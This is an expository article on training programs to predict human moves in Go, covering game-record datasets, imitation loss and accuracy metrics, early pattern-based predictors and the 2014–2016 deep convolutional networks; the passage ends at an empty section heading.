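# Predicting human moves in Go: training on game records to match human choices instead of winning

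## How Go is recorded and how move prediction is measured

Human move prediction in Go, a two-player board game, means training a program to identify the move a person would play in a given position, rather than the move that wins most often. The program learns from records of human games, and its score depends on how often it predicts the move the player chose, whether or not that move was good.

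Matching human choices and playing to win often call for different moves. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, took 2,000 positions from undecided middle games between strong amateurs and had KataGo, an open-source program that plays far above human level, pick a move in each. The amateurs had played KataGo's choice in 39.5% of them. Professionals seem to match AI programs no more often. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, matches their choices a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. By the counts in Carlson's *Matilda* (2026), professionals in 2025 tournament games played the top choice of a small KataGo network, which ranked moves by expected score margin, about 36% of the time. KataGo's human model, a network trained on human games, predicted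 the professional's move 55.5% of the time on almost exactly the same set of decisions.

These percentages come from different networks and different positions, so the gap between 36% and 39.5% means little. The gap between 36% and 55.5% means more because the decisions are nearly identical. Part of that gap is harmless, because two moves often lead to the same result and a program has to rank one of them first. In Carlson's 2025 games, the human model's top-ranked move lost a point or more, by the search's estimate, in only about a quarter of decisions. The rest of the gap presumably comes from habit, fashion, missed tactics and shortage of time, and a program that predicts human moves has to reproduce their effects.

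### Rules, ranks and handicaps

The full-sized board has 19 lines in each direction, which makes 361 intersections. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and the stones never move afterwards. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. An opponent who fills the last of those points captures the group and removes it. Each side walls off areas of the board as territory. When both players pass, they count their points, and the player with the larger total wins. White receives komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second. A player with no hope of winning can resign.

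Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu, an absolute beginner, down to 1 kyu, a fairly strong player, and then up from 1 dan to 6 dan (Moudřík and Neruda, 2015, *Evolving Non-linear Stacking Ensembles for Prediction of Go Player Attributes*). Online servers extend the dan ranks to 9 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, so a professional 9 dan and a 9 dan account on a server may not be equally strong.

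Amateur ranks also differ between servers and federations. In *Go, Baduk, Weiqi*, one player lists ranks of 4 dan on the Fox server, 1 dan on the KGS server and 2 kyu with the European Go Federation, a spread of five ranks. A program that imitates "1 dan" play therefore imitates the 1 dan players of whichever server supplied the games.

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each rank between the players. Lantz's *go lives* estimates that two handicap stones are worth about 18 or 19 points. In July 2026 Shin took two stones against KataGo and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). Handicap games start from lopsided positions that do not occur in even games, and both Carlson and Razlighi et al. exclude these games from their data.

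### What a game record holds

Players and servers store games as small, human-readable text files in the Smart Game Format (SGF). For each move, B or W gives the colour and two letters give the column and row, counted from the upper left corner, according to the explanation that accompanies PAIR Labs' *Self-Play Game Records of Go for Professional Level I*. For example, B[pd] is a black stone on the upper right star point. Other fields hold the players' names, the board size and the result, such as B+2.5 for a black win by two and a half points or W+R for a white win by resignation. KGS files also include the players' ratings and the date and time the game started, according to *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (2016).

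The main limitation of game records for move prediction is that they contain only the move played in each position, not the other moves the player considered. They also do not show how close the decision was, or whether the player calculated for ten minutes or answered by reflex.

### The main collections

Most work on human move prediction in Go draws on four sources of games, and the people in them differ a good deal.

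GoGoD, short for Games of Go on Disk, is a collection of professional games. Two British enthusiasts, T Mark Hall and John Fairbairn, compiled it by transcribing games, at first onto floppy disks that held 300 each. According to GoGoD's *About Us*, the first full database, in August 2001, had around 11,700 games, and the total had passed 79,000 by January 2014. The earliest game dates from 196 AD, according to Roads's review *GoGoD*. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) used only the games played after 1800.

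KGS is an online server whose public archive consists mostly of amateur games, though some of its strongest players are professionals. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison and colleagues, 2014) draws 29.4 million pairs of a position and the move played in it from 160,000 KGS games, or about 184 pairs per game. Lower dan players supplied more of those games than higher dan players. Carlson ends the sample at 2015, before the program AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, so that no player in it could have learned moves from a program of that strength.

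Fox, a Chinese server, covers the widest range of skill. *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) sampled 1,000 Fox games at each rank from 18 kyu to 9 dan. The raw files need some cleaning, so *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) kept only Fox games that lasted at least 50 moves, paired two players from the same rank group, and ended by passing or resignation rather than by a lost connection or an expired clock.

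Strong amateurs, professionals playing under usernames, and some AI programs all hold Fox's top rank, 9 dan. *2019 Games from Top Pros on Fox*, compiled by the forum user emerus, contains about 4,100 games that some fifteen leading players played there in a single year. Nearly all were against other top professionals, but a few were teaching games or small-board games. The program FineArt also plays on Fox, where any professional can challenge it with a two-stone handicap. A policy trained on "Fox 9 dan" games without further filtering learns from all of these players and programs.

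*Joe's Go Database* merges many sources into 515,749 training games by professionals and top amateurs, with roughly 10,000 more for validation and another 10,000 for testing. It keeps the players' ranks, the handicap, the komi, the result and the moves. It omits names and dates, so it can't be used to separate games by player or decade. Many games that ended in a counted score lacked the final passes, so the compiler added them. A program that learns from this database when to stop playing therefore learns partly from passes that were not in the original files.

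In research papers, "expert" and "professional" do not always mean that the moves came from professional players, so these labels need checking against the source of the records. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) uses the phrase "the expert's move" for both GoGoD, which contains professional games, and KGS, where most of the players are amateurs. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes a "professional Go dataset" of more than 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs, but its model learns to predict the moves KataGo recommends rather than the ones the players made. The PAIR Labs records are titled "professional level" but come from a program playing itself.

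### Imitation training

A policy is a function that takes a position and gives every legal move a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In recent work the policy is nearly always a neural network. Imitation training fits it to game records: for each recorded position the network produces its probabilities, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that the move the human played becomes more probable. Over N recorded positions s with human moves a, the quantity to minimise is the average

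L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(a | s).

With natural logarithms, a human move adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gave it probability 0.5, and 4.61 if the policy gave it probability 0.01. The formula ignores who won the game, so a blunder counts as much as a brilliant move. Training for win probability uses the result of the game as the target instead of the human move.

Hsueh and Ikeda use a small example that shows what this loss rewards. Ten players face the same position. Eight choose one move and two choose another. If the policy gives the popular move probability p and the other 1 − p, its average loss is

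−0.8 · log p − 0.2 · log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. The best possible policy gives each move a probability equal to the share of players who choose it, and this holds for any number of moves. If q(a) is the true share of players who choose move a, the expected loss is the entropy of q, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy's probabilities equal q. Imitation training therefore moves the policy toward the frequencies of human choices, and where people disagree, the ideal policy divides its probability among the moves they choose.

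### Matching accuracy, likelihood and the ceiling

Matching accuracy is the share of test positions in which the policy's most probable move is the one the human played. Razlighi and colleagues count about 296 legal points in a typical middle-game position, and a random legal move matches the human's about 0.35% of the time. The test positions must come from games the policy did not train on, because neighbouring positions in one game differ by a single move. Maddison and colleagues therefore divided their data by game before shuffling it.

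Accuracy looks only at the policy's first choice. Suppose that in the ten-player position model A gives the two moves 80% and 20%, while model B gives them 60% and 40%. Both put the popular move first, so both score 80%, although A has the proportions right and B does not. Hsueh and Ikeda separate the two with the likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to the moves people played:

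- Model A: (0.8⁸ × 0.2²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.61
- Model B: (0.6⁸ × 0.4²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.55

Overconfidence lowers the likelihood even more. A model that gave the two moves 95% and 5% would have the same accuracy but a likelihood of about 0.53, and one that gave the second move no chance would have a likelihood of zero.

Likelihood is the training loss L converted to a probability, e^(−L). Carlson reports an average loss of 1.447 for KataGo's human model on the 2025 professional games, which is a likelihood of about 0.24. Accuracy and likelihood can also diverge on real data. The model's accuracy was nearly the same on games between 5 and 6 dan KGS amateurs (52.3%) and on professional games from 2014 and 2015 (52.1%). The likelihoods were about 0.19 and 0.21, so the model gave the professionals' moves somewhat more probability even though its top choice matched them no more often.

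An accuracy of 52% or 55% should not be judged against 100%, because people choose different moves in the same position. If eight of ten players choose one move and two choose another, a model that knew the true frequencies would still mispredict the two. Over a whole test set, its accuracy would be the average share of people who pick the most popular move, and no policy with the same inputs can do better in the long run. More inputs can raise this limit. For example, a player's rank might help distinguish the eight from the two.

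Game records don't show the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, because outside the opening most positions occur only once, with one recorded move. Clark and Storkey thought a human expert would practically always find another expert's move within 40 guesses, but said it was unclear how well people would do at the task in general. Calibration gives a partial answer. A policy is calibrated if, for example, the moves it gives a 60% probability are played 60% of the time. Razlighi and colleagues show that such a policy's accuracy equals the average probability of its top move. This is the expected accuracy of that one policy, and a better policy might use distinctions that it misses. The ceiling for the 2025 professional games is therefore at least 55.5%, sampling error aside, and how much higher is unknown.

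To play games as well as predict moves, the policy needs a way to choose each move. Always playing the top move would match 80% of the ten players. Drawing moves at random in proportion to the model's probabilities would match 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²), but would reproduce the players' variety. A setting called temperature can be adjusted to get behavior between the two.

### Tree search

Everything so far concerns a policy that answers at once from the position in front of it. Strong programs also look ahead, and in Go they nearly always do it by Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs in steps called visits. On each visit the program starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, at every turn taking the move with the highest value of

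Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move).

Here Q is the average result found after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, and c is a constant that sets how much weight the policy gets. A move that the policy favors gets a large bonus when it has few visits, and the bonus shrinks as its visits increase. When the search reaches an unexamined position, a network estimates who is winning there, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move that led to it. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program usually plays the move it visited most. With a single visit, it doesn't look ahead, and the policy alone determines the move. In the amateur positions that Razlighi and colleagues tested, the top move of KataGo's policy matched the result of a 400-visit search 74.0% of the time, so searching changed the move in about one position in four.

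## Learning move patterns from professional games, up to 2013

In the mid-2000s the best Go programs still played like weak amateurs, while chess programs had already passed the best humans. Much of the difficulty came from the number of legal moves, usually 200 or more in a Go position against perhaps fifty in chess. Choosing among 200 moves at every turn gives 1.6 billion possible four-move sequences, compared with 10,000 when there are only ten choices. Programmers also lacked a quick way to judge who was ahead at the end of a sequence, because counting stones is a poor guide in Go.

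Araki, Yoshida and colleagues (2007) point out in *Move Prediction in Go with the Maximum Entropy Method* that strong players narrow the choice to a few moves before they calculate anything, apparently without noticing. Game records show which move the player finally chose, so researchers tried to learn from them which moves deserve attention. Deep networks overtook the methods they built from 2014 onward.

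In *Local Move Prediction in Go* (2003), one of the earlier attempts, van der Werf, Uiterwijk and colleagues fed hand-chosen facts about each move into a small neural network. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* reports that the network predicted the professional's move 25% of the time.

### Twelve million patterns

*Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) describes a program that extracted patterns from 181,000 professional games, containing about 45 million moves. For each move, the program recorded the arrangement of stones around the point played, using 14 nested areas, the largest of which covered the whole board. It treated rotations, mirror images and colour-swapped copies as the same pattern, and kept only the patterns that professionals had played at least twice, about 12 million in total.

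In a new position, the program finds the largest stored pattern that fits around each legal move, then ranks the moves by the strengths of their patterns. The program learns these strengths from the professionals' choices. In each recorded position, the pattern of the played move counts as beating the patterns of all the other legal moves.

The program stores each pattern's strength as a bell curve whose mean is the best estimate and whose spread is the uncertainty. The model assumes that a pattern's value varies somewhat from one position to the next, and that the player picks the move with the highest value in that position. After each recorded move, the program raises the mean of the chosen pattern and lowers the means of the rejected ones. The adjustment is larger when the player chooses a weak pattern over a strong one, much as an upset changes two players' ratings more than an expected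 result does.

Stern and colleagues tested the program on 4,400 other professional games. It ranked the professional's move first in 34% of positions and among the top five in 66%. They considered the 34% comparable to the performance of strong human players but did not report testing any. The program did best in the first 30 moves, when it often matched the whole board to a standard opening, and it could reproduce entire joseki, the standard sequences in the corners. As the board filled up, only small patterns matched, and the predictions got worse.

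### Coulom's formula

When a single pattern has to describe more about a move than the stones around it, each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of patterns, which leaves fewer examples to learn each one from. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, avoided this by splitting a move into features and giving each feature its own strength, written γ (gamma). The features include the shape around the move, its distance from the previous move, and whether it captures anything.

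The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess. If two players have strengths γ₁ and γ₂, the first beats the second with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). Coulom extended this to a contest among all the legal moves, with each move as a team of features. A team's strength is the product of its members' strengths, so

P(move) = (product of the strengths of the move's features) / (sum of these products over all legal moves).

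Suppose a position has only three legal moves, with the invented strengths below. A group is in atari when it has only one adjacent empty point left, so the opponent can capture it on the next turn.

| Move | Features and strengths | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | saves a group in atari (10), next to the last move (3) | 30 | 30/40 = 75% |
| B | puts an enemy group in atari (2), next to the last move (3) | 6 | 6/40 = 15% |
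| C | common corner shape (8), far from the last move (0.5) | 4 | 4/40 = 10% |

If move A were illegal, B would have a probability of 60% and C 40%. The ratio between them stays at 3 to 2 whatever other moves are legal, which is a strong assumption about how people choose.

Training starts with every strength at 1 and then corrects the strengths repeatedly. Coulom's correction rule amounts to

new γ = old γ × (times players chose a move with the feature) / (times the model predicted they would).

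For example, if the model's probabilities imply 900 moves next to the previous move across 1,000 positions, but the players made only 600, the strength of that feature falls from 3 to 3 × 600/900 = 2. Each prediction depends on all the strengths, so the program goes through the data repeatedly until the values settle. Coulom also added one imaginary win and one imaginary loss for each feature, which keeps a rare feature from getting an extreme strength from a few chance results.

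The learned strengths make sense to a Go player. Putting one's own stones in atari has a strength of 0.06. A move right beside the previous one gets 4.32 for its distance, about twenty times as much as a move on the far side of the board. Saving a group from a new atari gets 11.37, but only 0.70 if the group is caught in a ladder. In a ladder, one player keeps extending a group and the other keeps putting it back in atari, often right across the board.

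Coulom trained his model on 652 games that strong players, mostly not professionals, had played on KGS in January 2006, and tested it on 551 games from the following month. It predicted the human move 34.9% of the time. Its likelihood was about 0.07, compared with 0.19 for KataGo's human model on games between strong KGS amateurs. Training took about an hour. The same pairwise formula later became the basis of a model for estimating players' strength.

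### An early convolutional network

Stern and Coulom both had to decide in advance what counts as a pattern. In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sutskever and Nair (2008) let a network learn its own patterns from professional games. The input was a set of 19 by 19 grids, one marking the stones of the player to move and another the opponent's, together with the previous moves. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the input. At each point it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. Because the weights are the same at every point, the network can recognize a useful shape learned in one corner anywhere else on the board.

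The networks were tiny by later standards. A typical one had fifteen filters of 7 by 7 points, followed by a single filter of 5 by 5, according to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. These two layers gave each point a score that depended only on the 11 by 11 area around it. A softmax then turned the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. This is Coulom's formula in another form, because multiplying strengths is the same as adding their logarithms, but the network computed a move's strength from the stones instead of looking up a list of features.

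A single network predicted 34% of the professionals' moves. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, reached 37%.

### Why the percentages do not compare

All these methods predicted close to 34% of moves correctly. Araki and colleagues got 33.9% on 500 games from GoGoD, after training on 20,000. But Coulom's test games came from an amateur server and the others from professional play, and the training sets ranged from 652 games to 181,000, so a difference of one point doesn't show that one method is better than another. Coulom warned about such comparisons, and also doubted a 42% claim for the program Moyo Go Studio because its author had not explained clearly how he measured it.

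Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner (2012), in *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go*, trained each method on the same KGS games by strong amateurs, with the same shapes and additional features, and tested it on 1,000 other games. To do this, they extended Stern's method to handle teams of features. With 10,000 training games, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 37.9% for Coulom's and 37.4% for the extended version of Stern's. Doubling the training set raised the accuracy of Stern's only to 38.0%, while Coulom's ran out of memory.

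A much simpler method did worse, scoring 30.2%. It sets a feature's strength to the share of its appearances in which the player chose the move with that feature, regardless of how strong the alternatives were. Stern and colleagues had found that a similar shortcut ranked moves almost as well as their full model. The two results may not conflict, because Stern's program used one large pattern per move, whereas the simple method in the 2012 comparison had to combine several features and did so crudely, by adding their shares.

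Multiplying strengths assumes that a feature is worth the same whatever other features accompany it. Coulom thought this was probably wrong and suggested measuring common pairs of features separately. *Move Prediction in Go* (Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme, 2013) used a model that adds a term for each pair. Most pairs are too rare to learn separately, so the model gives every feature a short list of numbers and calculates the term for a pair from the two lists. Accuracy rose to just over 41%, about three percentage points above earlier predictors, with a larger gain in the middle and late game. This was about the highest accuracy that predictors built on hand-chosen features reached before deep networks.

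### What the predictors were for

Move predictors were used mainly inside Monte Carlo tree search. Programs of this period had no network to judge a new position, so they played the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves, recorded who won, and averaged the results of many playouts. If the moves are completely random, neither side answers obvious threats and the results carry little information. Drawing the moves from a predictor's probabilities makes the playouts resemble real games.

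Coulom's program Crazy Stone used its predictor for both playouts and search. Playouts have to be fast, so they used only features that are quick to compute, such as 3 by 3 shapes and simple captures. The search could run more slowly, so it used the full set of features to limit which moves it considered.

Searching only a fixed number of top-ranked moves risks excluding good ones. Stern's program, for example, ranked the professional's move among its first twenty in 86% of positions, so a search restricted to those twenty would never consider that move in the other 14%. Crazy Stone therefore started with the few best-ranked moves and added more as the search went on, a method called progressive widening. In Coulom's schedule, the tenth move is added after about 2,000 playouts from a position and the twentieth after about 60,000. Crazy Stone can still consider a good move with a low rank,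 but only in positions it searches thoroughly.

Coulom tested the learned patterns by playing Crazy Stone against GNU Go, a traditional program that did not use Monte Carlo search. On a small 9 by 9 board, Crazy Stone won 38% of games without the patterns, 68% with patterns in the playouts, and 91% when patterns also narrowed the search so that it spent less time on hopeless moves. On the full board, it lost all 192 games without patterns and all 192 with patterns only in the playouts. Narrowing the search as well raised the win rate to 37.5%, and quadrupling the thinking time raised it to 57%.

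### Why they did not play alone

Predictors played badly when they always chose their top-ranked move. Players who tried Stern's program put it between 10 and 15 kyu. It was strong in the opening and weak wherever the position required calculation. Coulom wrote that choosing moves this way produced "a terribly weak Go player" that made good-looking moves and then huge blunders. The predictors of van der Werf and Araki both lost to GNU Go.

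Araki and colleagues went through one of their program's losses move by move and found most of its moves acceptable. However, it misjudged a capture at move 130, the life of a group at move 206, and a connection at move 224. A group lives if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it surrounds two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Whether it can get those two points often depends on a sequence of moves not yet played. A pattern includes only stones already on the board, and usually only a few of them. In the 2012 comparison, the most frequently matched patterns covered between 9 and 21 points. Patterns of that size look the same whether a ladder works or fails, because the stone that decides it may be in the opposite corner.

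Other computations can supply some of this information. Coulom's ladder feature came from a separate check, and another feature used 63 random playouts to estimate who would own each point. These features improved the ranking, but the program still chose moves without considering the opponent's reply. Matching accuracy barely reflects this weakness, because a blunder that loses a large group counts as one missed prediction, just as choosing a different but equally good move does.

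Professional games contain few bad moves, so a program trained on them learns little about how to respond to one. This worried Araki and colleagues because their predictor used the previous four moves as features, and in a real game some of those would be mistakes by the program or its opponent. Stern and colleagues noticed that their program seemed to play better against stronger opponents, whose moves kept the game closer to the positions in its training records.

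## Deep networks that play by prediction alone, 2014 to 2016

The pattern predictors of the 2000s were useful inside a tree search but played badly without one. In December 2014, two groups independently published deep convolutional networks that beat GNU Go in most games without looking ahead. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh described theirs in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*. Chris Maddison of the University of Toronto and three colleagues at Google described a larger one in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Within about two years, networks of this kind held dan ranks on KGS.

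### From the board to 361 probabilities

The input is a stack of 19 by 19 grids called planes. Each plane records one fact about every point, usually as a 1 or a 0. One plane might have a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone, and another might have a 1 wherever a stone belongs to a group with exactly two liberties (empty points next to the group).

The first layer slides a set of filters over these planes, as Sutskever and Nair's small network did in 2008. In Maddison's network, each first-layer filter covers 5 by 5 points on all 36 planes, so it has 900 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies the inputs by the filter's weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. The totals for each filter form a new grid, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A border of zeros around the board keeps the new grids at 19 by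 19.

The next layer applies 3 by 3 filters to the new grids, so it responds to arrangements of patterns instead of arrangements of stones, and later layers build on it in the same way. The network needs to replace negative totals with zero because otherwise its layers would only add and multiply by constants, and any number of them would be equivalent to one.

A 3 by 3 filter reaches one line in each direction, but each layer extends that reach. In Maddison's largest network, a point's score can depend on stones up to 14 lines away, compared with five lines in a typical network of 2008. The last layer gives each point a score, and a softmax turns the 361 scores into probabilities. The program discards illegal points and, in policy-only play, chooses the most probable of the rest. None of the 361 outputs represents a pass, so Clark and Storkey had their program pass whenever its opponent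 did.

Aja Huang, one of Maddison's co-authors, broke down the network's 2.3 million parameters in a mailing-list thread, also titled *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. About a quarter are biases, because each filter has a separate bias for every point on the board. This lets the network score the same shape differently at the edge and in the centre.

### What each input adds

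Clark and Storkey measured the value of several inputs by retraining a five-layer network without them. With all the inputs included, the network predicted 36.8% of professional moves. The table combines their results with what others reported about the remaining inputs.

| Input | What it marks | Effect on matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberties | whether a stone's group has one, two, or three or more | 1.1 points lower without it |
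| Ko | a point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture | 0.2 points lower without it |
| Edge | points outside the board | no loss without it |
| Recent moves | where the last few stones went | 12.8 points lower without it, in a 2008 network |
| Ladders | moves that capture in a ladder | a small gain, with no figure given |

Ko is a position in which the two players could capture a single stone back and forth forever, so the rules make the second player wait a turn before recapturing. It has little effect on average accuracy because only 2.4% of the professional moves in the data were made under this restriction.

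Maddison's network also had input planes for the number of liberties a stone would have after being played, the number of stones it would capture, and the rank of the player to move. Without the rank planes, a network trained on all the KGS games would mostly imitate the lower dan players, who supplied more of them, while training only on the strongest players' games would waste most of the data. With rank as an input, the network could learn from every game and still imitate a 9 dan. Maddison and colleagues tested this by playing their network against a fixed ten-layer network that had no rank input. Their network won 49% of games when set to 1 dan, 60% at 5 dan and 68% at 9 dan.

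Recent moves have by far the largest measured effect. Without them, the accuracy of one of Sutskever and Nair's networks fell 12.8 points, from 34.6% to 21.8%. Go players often reply near the last move, as Huang noted, so its location considerably narrows down where the next one will be.

Clark and Storkey nevertheless left recent moves out on purpose. Apart from ko, the order in which stones were played doesn't affect which move is best, and they wanted the network to learn from the stones instead of learning to play near the previous move. Like Araki and colleagues, they also worried that the previous move in a real game might be a blunder. On the mailing list, David Silver, another of Maddison's co-authors, guessed that Clark and Storkey's network would have come close to 50% accuracy with recent moves as input. In the same discussion, Stefan Kaitschick called using the last move "a kind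 of self-delusion", and Petr Baudis, co-author of the search program Pachi, replied that people rely heavily on it too.

Whether to give the program the last move as an input depends on what the program is for. If people respond to the last move out of habit, a program meant to predict them should be given that move, even if it makes the program play worse.

### Eight views of the same board

A Go position can be rotated or mirrored into eight versions that are equivalent for play. The simplest way to use this symmetry is to train the network on randomly turned copies, as Maddison's group did. Clark and Storkey instead built the symmetry into the network by forcing weights in mirrored places to be equal. Mirroring the board then mirrors the output exactly, and the network has about an eighth as many separate weights to learn. Without this constraint, their five-layer network was 1.8 percentage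 points less accurate, a larger drop than from removing any single input they tested.

The advantage of symmetric filters seems to disappear in larger networks. When Maddison's group tried them, a three-layer network's prediction accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3%, but a six-layer network's fell from 49.6% to 49.4%. A large network trained on enough rotated positions probably learns the symmetry by itself.

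A third method leaves the network unchanged but runs it on all eight rotations and reflections of a position, maps the predictions back to the original orientation, and adds them together. In Cazenave's *Residual Networks for Computer Go*, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 58.5%.

### Whose moves they predicted

Clark and Storkey trained one copy of their best network, which had eight layers, on 81,000 GoGoD games and another on 86,000 games by high-ranked KGS players. Training each copy took about four days on a single graphics card. On games left out of training, the first predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games, and the second predicted 44.4% of moves in KGS games. The GoGoD network did best in the opening and the endgame and worst in the complicated middle game. Sometimes the move a professional chose was not among the network's top forty choices.

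Maddison's twelve-layer network predicted the human move in 55.2% of two million positions held out from training. The paper's abstract describes the data as professional games, which is wrong, or at least very misleading. According to the data section, the games came from KGS and the players varied in rank, so the result is for server games, most of them between amateurs.

That accuracy would probably have been a few points lower on GoGoD. Clark and Storkey's network was 3.3 points less accurate there than on KGS, and Cazenave's later networks scored 58.2% on KGS and 54.6% on GoGoD. Professionals aren't necessarily harder to predict in general, since KataGo's human model predicted strong amateurs and professionals almost equally well. The collections also differ in their time limits and the years they cover.

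The abstract also reports that the network equalled the accuracy of a 6 dan player. The player, Huang, predicted 52% of moves, with a margin of 5.8 points. If the margin is a standard error, he was tested on only about 75 positions. Silver wrote that Huang had been tired, and invited others to try 200 positions each. The comparison shows that the network's accuracy was in the range of a strong amateur's, but it doesn't show which of the two was better.

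### Better prediction and better play

Both groups played their networks against GNU Go at its highest level. In the table below, the networks that take recent moves as input are Maddison's and the others are Clark and Storkey's. Accuracy is on KGS games unless otherwise noted.

| Network | Recent moves as input | Matching accuracy | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | yes | 37.5% | 3.4% |
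| 3 layers, 128 filters each | yes | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers | yes | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers | yes | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers | yes | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| 5 layers, GoGoD | no | 36.8% | 71% |
| 8 layers, GoGoD | no | 41.1% | 87% |
| 8 layers, KGS | no | 44.4% | 86% |

Accuracy and strength rise together within Maddison's series of networks, but not when that series is compared with Clark and Storkey's. Clark and Storkey's eight-layer network won about as often as Maddison's six-layer one, although its accuracy was almost seven points lower. Their five-layer network beat GNU Go regularly, while Maddison's smallest network nearly always lost at a similar accuracy. Clark and Storkey gave the obvious explanation, that knowing the recent moves helps to predict a person's next move but doesn't help much to find a good one. The networks also differ in structure, so the comparison can't confirm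 that explanation.

GNU Go was not a strong opponent by 2014. Clark and Storkey rated it at 6 to 8 kyu and the search program Fuego at 2 to 3 kyu. Their networks won 12% and 14% of games against Fuego, which suggested that the networks played at about 4 or 5 kyu.

Maddison's group tested the network against several programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. The abstract reports parity with a search that simulates two million positions per move. That search was Pachi with 10,000 playouts per move, each about 200 moves long, and the network won 47.4% of games against it. When Pachi had 100,000 playouts per move, the network won only 11%. Against Fuego, it won 23% of games at 10,000 playouts and 12.5% at 100,000.

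This was still a remarkable result for a program that does not look ahead. The ten-layer version scored 55% on its training positions and 54.5% on new ones. The small gap means the network was not memorising its data, so a larger one could be expected to do better. AlphaGo's developers, who included Huang and Silver, trained an imitation network of similar design for their program.

### Three moves instead of one

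Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University made the network larger and gave it a harder task. Their program Darkforest, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, has twelve layers with up to 384 filters each. Later versions have three softmax outputs instead of one, which predict the next move, the opponent's reply, and the move after that. All three are trained to match the game record, but the program uses only the first during play.

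Tian and Zhu added the extra outputs so that each position would supply three moves to learn from, and because a network that has to predict the continuation should learn features that reflect a plan, not just the most natural next stone. Their input was simpler than Maddison's, with 21 or 25 planes instead of 36. They gave each stone a number that shrinks with age, to about 0.37 after ten moves, instead of listing the last few moves separately.

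The network predicted 57.1% of KGS moves, two points more than Maddison's, but the difference in playing strength was much larger. The best version, darkfores2, won 72.6% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 playouts, while Maddison's network had won 11% against an earlier version of Pachi. Networks trained to predict two or three moves had win rates against Pachi 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those trained to predict one, although all of them were about equally good at predicting the next move.

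Only part of that improvement came from predicting further ahead. Darkfores2 learned from professional games instead of KGS games, and Tian and Zhu had tuned its training more carefully. Its larger size also helped. A smaller network they built, with about as many parameters as Maddison's, won 43% or 56% of games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts, depending on whether Pachi could search during its opponent's turn. Maddison's network had won 47.4%.

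### Ranks on KGS

Games against other programs give only a rough idea of a program's rank, because programs have peculiar weaknesses. Tian and Zhu therefore put their programs on KGS, where each played around 100 games a day against people. The first, trained to predict a single move, settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan. It won 620 of 685 games against players ranked 2 to 5 kyu, and 63 of 113 against 1 dan players. The second reached a strong 2 dan, while darkfores2 reached a stable 3 dan and once beat a 6 dan player three times in a row.

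Cazenave's networks did slightly better. They are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making deep networks easier to train. One with 20 layers, trained on games by KGS players of 6 dan and above, reached 3 dan, and one with 28 layers, trained on professional games, reached 4 dan. Both moved almost instantly. Cazenave found that some opponents exploited a policy that always picks the same move in the same position, so the program chose at random among moves that scored nearly as well as the best one.

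At this level, accuracy no longer helped much in choosing between networks. Cazenave held a tournament between ten versions of a network, saved at successive points of the same training run. Two versions had the same measured accuracy, 54.1%, but one won 54% of its games and the other 45%.

In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, KataGo's developer David Wu recalled that the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen had networks trained on human moves that reached low to middle dan without search, and that other programs on KGS got as far as 4 or 5 dan. Wu dated the start of this to around 2013, a year or more before the first publications. Wu gave the ranks from memory, but they agree well with the published ones.

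In a later student project, *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Barratt and Pan (2019) trained a 23-layer network on 53,000 professional games for five days on one consumer graphics card. It predicted 47% of moves in its test set, beat GNU Go, and beat 10 kyu players on the Online Go Server. They had hoped to reach 1 dan, but depth alone was not enough, since the network had nearly twice as many layers as Maddison's.

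### Good shape and lost ladders

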